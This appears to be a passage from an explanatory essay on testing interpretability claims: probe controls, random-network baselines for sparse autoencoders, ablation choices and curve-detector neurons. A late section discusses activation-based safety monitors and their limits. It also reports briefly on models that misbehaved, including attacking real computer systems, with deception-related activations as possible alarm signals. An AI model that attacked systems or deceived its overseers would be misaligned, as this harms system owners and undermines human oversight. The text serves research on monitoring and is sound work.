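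In Saphra's main example, some researchers concluded that language models represent sentence structure because words that are close together on a syntax tree have similar activations. But such words also tend to occur together in text, so a trained model could show these similarities whether or not it represents sentence structure. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", for instance, "football" and "match" are neighbours on the tree and also form a common phrase. Saphra does believe that some models process sentences hierarchically, but her evidence comes from training. These models learn local relations first, and they learn long-range ones more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases.

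She ran into the problem in her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, some of which generalised better than others. They suspected that each run became trapped in one cluster, but the worse cluster could equally have been a stage that every run passes through, some more slowly than others. The final models were consistent with both explanations. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to a better one.

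Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints, which takes little extra work where developers have published them. This shows how the results changed during training, but it is still observation, and she says that causal claims require interventions. She is also wary of interventions on finished models, because a changed activation may be unlike any that occurred in training and can make the network behave erratically.

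### One neuron with three meanings

Whether a pattern comes from the collection of inputs is easier to test, because it only takes a second collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used four collections to study BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers. The researchers ran the model on 624,712 sentences from the question site Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a corpus of online novels. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

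On Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. Its top sentences from the novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a convincing label and no sign that anything was wrong with it. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns in each neuron they annotated.

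They also checked how easily people see patterns. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction in the 768 numbers or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The 14 per cent suggests that the annotators' imagination accounts for only a small part of the result, although they varied a lot. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. The 82 per cent is more damaging because random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, yet there is no reason to think that BERT uses a direction picked at random. On these figures, finding a pattern does not help to distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

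The explanation is largely geometric. If each sentence is a point, with similar sentences close together, then a neuron's top sentences are the points furthest in one direction. The neighbours of the furthest point tend to be far out too, so the top ten usually resemble one another. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the furthest points in the same direction are about different things in different collections. Unusual sentences appear repeatedly. For example, a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. However, the effect persisted after the researchers left out the most distant tenth of the sentences.

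BERT did have some directions with a more stable meaning. The team divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is still far above the chance rate, which would be less than one in a million if the collections were independent, but most of the patterns found in one collection did not hold in all four.

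*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a reply for neurons that raise the probability of a specific next word. These neurons should behave more consistently, because their labels describe their effect on the output, not the topic of the text. The study also drew each set of prompts from at least two of the many text sources in The Pile. Its authors accept that a neuron whose strongest activations all occur in one kind of text could still mislead them.

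### Convincing labels for random networks

A different control applies the same method to a network that has learned nothing. If the method finds meaningful features there too, finding them in a trained network does not show that training put them there. Heap and colleagues applied this control to SAEs using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on each published model, on the same model before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE.

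In many settings, especially in the larger models, the label scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. For example, the label for one feature in a randomised 6.9-billion-weight network describes nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. The feature's top passages mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature responds to the token "Stark", but the labelling model described it as a concept.

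A random network can have such features because it processes its input consistently. Each token enters as a fixed list of numbers, and the same random arithmetic turns that list into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for "Stark". Heap and colleagues checked this with another control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random list, and scores fell close to chance.

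So the labels do track something real, but what they track may be no more than which word is present. The researchers found a measure that separates the networks better. For each feature, let *pₜ* be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*, and calculate the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*

A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features had both a high entropy and an accurate label, as a feature for an abstract topic would. Entropy stayed low in the random networks. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average label score does not prove that SAEs have found something the model learned to compute, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

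In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. They either fixed that part at random values or limited how far its directions could move from a random start. Label scores were almost as high as for ordinary SAEs, at 0.87 against 0.90. The versions with entirely fixed parts are the cleaner test, because the limited-movement version still leaves training considerable freedom. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the final and initial directions, which allows a learned component perpendicular to the initial direction and up to 0.6 times the length of the final one.

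The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an SAE recovers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a good result.

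### The dead salmon

Other methods have also given similar results on trained and random networks. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. Several methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect many such cases and compare them to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested a great many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Anyone who tests all 768 numbers in a BERT layer at the usual 5 per cent threshold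 should likewise expect about 38 false positives.

Méloux and colleagues ran a BERT with random weights on 300 film-review sentences. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

The analogy is imperfect because the salmon had no access to the photographs, so any link to them was an accident. A random network does receive the text, and words such as "awful" leave traces in its activations. The probe's success can therefore correctly show that the activations contain information about the text, but it is a mistake to treat that success as showing what the network has learned or does.

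For this reason the proposed remedy goes beyond a correction for multiple tests. The researcher chooses a statistic *T*, such as a probe's accuracy or a label score, and applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5 per cent level, since a single tie raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095.

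Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three claims. For film reviews, probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the latitude and longitude of place names in a small Pythia model, the final layers passed, even against copies that kept the trained model's input lists.

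A feature that passes the test owes something to training, but the network may not use it, because by-products and vestiges also come from training and would pass as easily. A feature that fails may still be useful. The direction for "Stark" exists before training, and a trained model could use it. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the correction "a very low bar". They attribute the deeper problem to identifiability, since several incompatible explanations can fit everything a researcher has recorded.

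### Reading the weights

The case against observation is strongest for activations and attention maps. Some of what a researcher can read in a finished model is of a different kind. In a simple network, a neuron computes

*a* = max(0, Σ *wᵢ* *aᵢ* + *b*)

from the activations *aᵢ* of the previous layer, where *b* is a constant. If *wᵢ* is 2 and the sum is above zero, raising *aᵢ* by 1 raises *a* by 2. That is a statement about what an intervention would do, and the researcher can make it without running one. Pearl's rule about passive data does not forbid this, because the weights are the equations that generate the data.

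Weights are most conclusive when they show that a connection is absent. In the five-unit network, for example, unit C had no outgoing connections. An existing connection is weaker evidence of function, since unit A had one and removing A alone changed nothing. A large weight from a neuron that never fires also has no effect, so interpreting weights requires looking at activations too.

In large models, weights are rarely exactly zero and the connections are hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if one polysemantic neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They also say that they did not understand the role of many small weights, even in a well-studied circuit.

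### Neurons that detect curves

The best case for observation comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one of its early layers that seemed to respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. They separated several claims that the word "detects" can cover. One is that curves themselves make a neuron fire, rather than something that often appears with curves. Another is that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They also claimed that each neuron has no important second role, and that the ten together cover all orientations.

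The researchers focused on neuron 379. Images optimised to activate it always contained a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Many of the real photographs that activated it most showed clocks. That result alone would fit a clock detector equally well, so the researchers traced the activation back through the weights to the previous layer and found that the curves in the images were responsible.

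Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without curves. Almost all the strong activations were for curves. But strong activations are rare, and the neuron usually fires weakly on something less clear. To allow for this, the team weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. (If a neuron fires 90 times at strength 1 and 10 times at strength 20, the strong firings are 10 per cent of the count but 69 per cent of the weighted total.) On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and inspection did turn up faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but these problems may not account for the full 45 per cent.

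Drawn images are better evidence than the collected photographs. The team rendered curves of every orientation and radius, and some raised the neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp corners excited it less, but its response grew as the corners became rounder. The choice of photographs cannot explain this pattern, because the drawings did not come from that collection.

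The weights supported the same account. Neuron 379 takes its input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors, with positive weights laid out along the shape of a curve. Neurons that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also reports a test in which the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following what they had found in InceptionV1. Its artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did, which would be unlikely if the researchers had merely imagined the account.

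These results are strong evidence that the neurons carry information about curves and that later layers use it. The researchers went well beyond looking at top examples by varying the inputs, examining the connections between neurons and testing predictions. The results do not show how much worse InceptionV1 would classify images without these ten neurons, or whether it could have learned the task without forming curve detectors.

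Even here, part of the pattern may be a by-product. The neurons fire slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve. This could be useful, since clock faces and wheels have such lines, or it could be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors out of edge detectors. The team found no explanation clearly more likely than the others. The claim about covering all orientations has also needed revision. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find further curve detectors that had not been apparent from single neurons.

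The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that a glance is usually enough to find a neuron's main role. Saphra similarly concedes that ancient people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood, but she jokingly adds that brains are refrigerators, which recalls Aristotle's view that the brain cools the blood. A first impression was right about neuron 379 but would have been wrong about neuron 221 in BERT, and the researchers needed further tests to know whether theirs was correct.

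### From a label to a testable hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the source of hypotheses and object to it only when it takes the place of a test. They show in four steps how to strengthen a vague idea about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing.

| Hypothesis | Version | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Very weak** | Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network functions | No result could refute it, because "foundation" has no definite meaning |
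| **Weak** | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons | Refutable, but such neurons could exist without being important |
| **Average** | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names a causal role, an experiment and a result |
| **Strong** | Removing neurons selective for a feature should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on directions across neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage | Predicts where the damage falls and how large it is, and includes a rival explanation |

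Finding a neuron with a clear pattern among its top examples confirms only the weak version. For the curve detectors, the strong version predicts that removing neuron 379 harms recognition of clocks and wheels more than recognition of bookshelves, and that removing a less selective neuron does less harm. Equal damage to clocks and bookshelves would count against the strong version. No damage would be harder to interpret, because other neurons might have compensated, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

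## What correlation across inputs can show

A correlation between a feature's activation and some property of the input, such as whether a review is favourable, uses every input, while a label may be based on only the ten that activate the feature most. Other people can check the resulting number, which will be low for a supposed French neuron that fires just as strongly on Spanish. The measurement still covers only one trained model.

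### How a probe works

To build a sentiment probe, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations *a* at one layer. The commonest kind of probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Here *w* is a direction, *w* · *a* is the activation along it and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If *w* · *a* + *b* is 2, the probability that the review is favourable is 0.88, and if it is −2, the probability is 0.12. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on reviews left out of its training.

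Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads sentiment from the activations at layer 12 and gets 92 per cent of test reviews right. This score estimates how often the probe would be right about a new review from the same source. If the test had 1,000 reviews, the standard error would be √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 90 and 94 per cent. More reviews would narrow this range, but the estimate would still apply only to reviews from that source.

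A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT's activations to mark the names of people, places and other entities, and it labelled 93.5 per cent of words correctly. But most words are not part of a name, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 86.1 per cent, so the probe avoided only about half of the baseline's errors. Their probe for detailed parts of speech scored slightly lower, at 89.5 per cent, but the most common answer would have scored only 13.2 per cent, so this probe avoided 88 per cent of the baseline's errors.

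### Testing a probe on random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising the usual label for each word. The word "table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word from its activations can learn to label it a noun, even if the activations don't separately encode anything about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "table" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The language model could not have learned this rule, because the researchers had only just made it up, so a probe has to memorise it word by word. Their measure is

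selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They applied it to probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the largest one learned the random tags nearly as well. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

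We cannot tell from the large probe's score whether it used grammatical information or memorised, so a selectivity of 4.5 does not show that the activations contain little grammatical information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, interprets low selectivity in the same way.

Random labels are also an imperfect control. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe must first identify the word, so its score on random tags depends partly on how easily it can read the word's identity from the activations. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method got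 74.5 per cent of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it gets a single random tag, so the best possible model for the control task purely memorises.

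It therefore makes sense to design the control around the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that read activations from a model's written reasoning and predict whether patching with them will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well merely by telling early activations from late ones. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one language model and 0.26 for another. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

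The gap can be far larger on artificial tasks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes identified whether a running count was odd or even with at least 99.97 per cent accuracy. Control probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, so memorisation cannot explain the gap.

### A sentiment probe that reads topic

A probe can be highly selective and still read something other than the intended property, so the survey goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode that property. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 reviews, and most of the film reviews happen to be favourable while most of the restaurant reviews are not.

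| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| **Films** | 450 | 50 |
| **Restaurants** | 50 | 450 |

One direction in the model has an activation of +1 on film reviews and −1 on restaurant reviews, whatever the reviewer thought. A sentiment probe on this direction learns to predict "favourable" at +1 and "unfavourable" at −1. It correctly classifies 450 film reviews and 450 restaurant reviews, or 90 per cent of the total, and it will do about as well on new reviews from the same source. If the researcher labels each review at random instead, the probe scores about 50 per cent, since its input has only two values. Its selectivity is therefore about 40 points, well above that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, although the direction contains no information about sentiment beyond what topic supplies.

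Suppose the researcher collects another 1,000 reviews in which sentiment and topic are independent, with 250 in each cell of the table. The same probe correctly classifies 250 film reviews and 250 restaurant reviews, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. Its accuracy equals the share of reviews with the expected pairing of sentiment and topic, so it would be 10 per cent if only 10 per cent of the reviews had that pairing.

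Balanced test data expose the problem, and so do several other designs. The researcher can measure the probe's accuracy on the film reviews alone. The probe calls all of them favourable, which is right for 90 per cent of them but no better than always giving the most common answer. The researcher can also rewrite each review to change the opinion but not the topic, and the probe's output would stay the same. A third design is to shuffle the sentiment labels within each topic and train a control probe on them. This control probe would also score 90 per cent, so selectivity would fall to zero.

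All of these designs work only if someone has thought to check for topic. They also need suitable data. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires examples in which one changes and the other does not. If every film review were favourable and every restaurant review unfavourable, a researcher could not distinguish the two properties, however many reviews they had.

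A probe that fails on balanced reviews was relying on topic, but the model may still have a sentiment feature. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of directions, and a probe with access to all of them may rely on topic because the sentiment signal is weaker. Training a new probe on the balanced reviews would test whether sentiment can be decoded.

Confounds like this occur in published datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes read the activations at the last token, and in that dataset the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe also responded most to punctuation.

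### Properties that the task cannot use

A probe may detect exactly the property it is named after even if the network does not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks were trained only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, 69,652 pairs in total, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others were trained on an equally large sample of the ordinary data. The researchers then probed both groups for tense using new sentences in the present and the past. They did the same for whether the subject, or the object, was singular or plural.

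| Probe accuracy (%), where chance is 50 | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Tense** | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| **Number of the subject** | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| **Number of the object** | 76.1 | 75.5 |

These figures are for one of the four network designs, and the others gave similar results. A score of 83 per cent for tense is no evidence that a network uses tense in this task, because networks that did not need tense scored the same.

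Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers that an earlier program had derived from which words occur together. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell from about 82 to 61 per cent. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many concepts. But 61 per cent is still above chance, and even with random vectors, accuracy depended little on whether tense had varied in training.

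An artificial task gives clearer evidence that probes can detect information a network doesn't need. The networks read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and judged whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units. Networks with spare capacity apparently retain some information that is irrelevant to their task.

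These networks were tiny by present standards. The experiment would be hard to repeat on a general language model because almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word. Researchers can therefore rarely be sure that a property is useless, though they can remove it and observe the effect.

### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the removal is

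*a* ← *a* − (*w* · *a*) *w*

which sets the activation along *w* to zero and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property along other directions. The researchers therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until a linear probe did no more than one point better than the commonest answer. They applied this to BERT's final layer and passed the result to the step that predicts words. Any removal might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

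| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammatical dependency** | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| **Detailed part of speech** | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| **Broad part of speech** | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| **Names** | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| **Start of a phrase** | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
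| **End of a phrase** | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly, a figure so high because the word was visible in the input. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, so prediction did not depend on it at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Removing the broad part-of-speech categories, however, lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions. Only the removal of phrase boundaries had minimal effect, although Joshi and colleagues cite the experiment as showing this for part-of-speech information.

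Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (*p* = 0.871). With only six properties, a correlation would need to be about 0.9 to be significant, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate relationship. The largest effect, from removing dependency information, is not very informative either, because it took away 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because so few directions were removed and because it contradicts the idea that a network uses whatever a probe can accurately detect.

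Even that result depends on whether BERT can see the word. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with hidden words, its accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word, even though it can do without them when the word is visible.

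### Readable reasoning in latent models

The same question has come up for latent reasoning models. Most language models reason by producing text, but a latent reasoning model feeds a list of activations back into itself as the next input, for several steps, before it answers. Researchers call these lists thoughts and have tried to interpret them. In Coconut, a model that solved puzzles about routes through a network of linked items, the thoughts seemed to hold several candidate routes and then narrow them down, like a search that explores all branches at once. In another model, CODI, the thoughts on arithmetic problems often decoded to the intermediate results of the calculation, as if they served as a scratchpad.

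In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these patterns came from the proposed reasoning process. They trained a control model on the same curriculum as Coconut, but replaced the fed-back activations with learned tokens that were the same for every problem. The search pattern appeared in the control too. When they kept the feedback but shuffled the stages of the curriculum, the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, the control's thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

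They then removed the thoughts from each trained model and measured its accuracy again.

| Model | Routes (%) | Routes, thoughts removed (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Arithmetic, thoughts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coconut** | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| **Coconut, lessons mixed** | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| **CODI** | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| **Control without feedback** | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

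Coconut appeared to search on the route puzzles, but it did just as well on them without its thoughts. It depended heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic, where the search pattern was largely absent. The comparison between CODI and the control also counts against judging whether a model uses its thoughts by how readable they are. The control's thoughts decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's, but removing them lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI.

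Changing a model's thoughts can affect its answers even if it performs well without them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the thoughts to which the models' errors were most sensitive and amplified them strongly. On the route puzzles, this changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. The version of Coconut with mixed lessons got 8 points better at arithmetic without its thoughts, which is hard to explain simply. The main experiments used GPT-2 small with six thoughts per problem and a separate model for each task, so larger latent reasoning models may behave differently. Still, the controls show that neither pattern was good evidence for the mechanism researchers had inferred from it.

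### When prediction is enough

For some purposes it does not matter whether a network uses what a probe reads. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm although it does not cause one. Likewise, the probe that reads topic will keep classifying nine reviews in ten correctly as long as the mix of reviews stays the same. A company can flag dangerous requests using a signal that correlates with danger, without knowing what the signal does in the model or whether changing it would steer the output. Ravichander and colleagues also accept probes as a way to find out what information another program could get from a network's activations.

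The test data must resemble the inputs the monitor will run on, including in how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a test set where half of the requests are dangerous, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, 100,000 requests will produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. The monitor may still be useful for choosing which requests to examine.

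SAE features looked promising for building such detectors because each is supposed to correspond to one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with two classes each, covering questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset, they selected up to 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google.

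For each dataset, the researchers selected the method that performed best on validation data and measured its performance on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes made average test performance slightly worse. Including them also gave no meaningful average gain when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other or corrupted some of the labels, although they had expected SAEs to help most in such difficult conditions.

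An earlier test by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When SAE probes could use every token in a text and ordinary probes could use only the last, the SAE probes did better on 19.6 per cent of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. The labels on SAE features did help the researchers notice the punctuation problem in the ChatGPT data. One feature also did better than an ordinary probe on grammar examples that were apparently mislabelled in the dataset.

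SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar inputs. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature never fired on the French phrase. The words "living room" and the idea of a living room nearly always occur together in English text, so the researchers could not tell from a high English score whether the feature tracked the words or the idea. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that fit several interpretations of a feature, and do not consider them a reason to abandon SAEs.

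Developers now have a strong reason to want monitors that read activations. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

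Lindsey also describes investigations into why models misbehaved, including cases in which they attacked real computer systems. Activations associated with deception may be enough for a monitor to raise an alarm, but investigators must intervene on those activations before they can conclude that the activations caused an attack.

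## What removing a feature can show

Ablation is the most direct test of whether a trained model needs a feature. The researcher removes the feature, runs the model again and sees what changes. If a model stops continuing French text in French when its French neuron is silenced, it needed that neuron at run time, at least for that text. But later layers still take the neuron's output as input, so the researcher has to choose a value to put in its place, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

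### Choosing a replacement value

The researcher can set the activation to 0 (zero ablation), to the feature's average over some collection of inputs (mean ablation) or to its value on another input, drawn at random (resample ablation). In each case the researcher picks a measure *m* of the output, such as the score that the model gives to the correct next word, and averages the effect of the removal over *N* inputs:

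AE = (1/*N*) Σ [*m*(*xᵢ*) − *m*(*xᵢ* | do(*z* = *rᵢ*))]

Here *z* is the feature and *rᵢ* is its replacement value on input *xᵢ*. A positive effect means that removing the feature lowers the measure.

Suppose the French neuron's activation is 10 on French text and 8 on English text, and a later layer subtracts 9 from the activation and adds the result to the score of French words. On French text, the ablations then have very different effects.

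| Replacement | Activation | Added to the score of French words | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +1 | |
| Mean of French and English texts | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled from an English text | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| Resampled from another French text | 10 | +1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −9 | 10 |

Mean ablation removes the information about the language that the neuron passes to the later layer. Resampling from an English text also supplies the opposite information. Zero ablation has ten times the effect of mean ablation, but only because the neuron's activation is never near 0 in normal use. Mueller notes that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled, except for units whose activation is normally 0, such as SAE features.

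Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If *c* is the midpoint between the feature's values on the two prompts and Δ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own, a replacement value *v* amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(*c* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the feature its value on the other prompt. For the French neuron, *c* is 9 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation is a dose of −9. A researcher who zeroes or resamples a feature does not choose the dose, which depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. This is a good reason to report results for several replacement values.

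If removing a feature changes a trained model's behavior, the result shows only that the feature affects that model on similar inputs and with the same replacement value. Suppose mean ablation of a neuron lowers the score of French words on a thousand news articles. The model may still write French, because a French word may still have the highest score. The ablation may also have a different effect on poetry. And the result does not show that the model needed the neuron to learn French because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, the rest of the network trained with the neuron present.

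A removal experiment also has to measure the model's own output. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports removing a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotion from the activations of three language models. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell, and removing random directions of matched size caused no similar drop. The paper takes this as evidence that the direction was "doing the work". But the classifications came from a separate probe, which the researchers had trained on the unaltered activations of the same layer. The experiment therefore shows that the probe relied on the direction, but not that the model does.

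### One feature, many carriers

A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that does damage. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a model trained on product reviews. This single unit's activation tracked whether a review was favourable. Leavitt and Morcos report that removing it had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect and label sentiment. That ability therefore did not depend on this one neuron, but the neuron may have done nothing or been one of several doing the same job.

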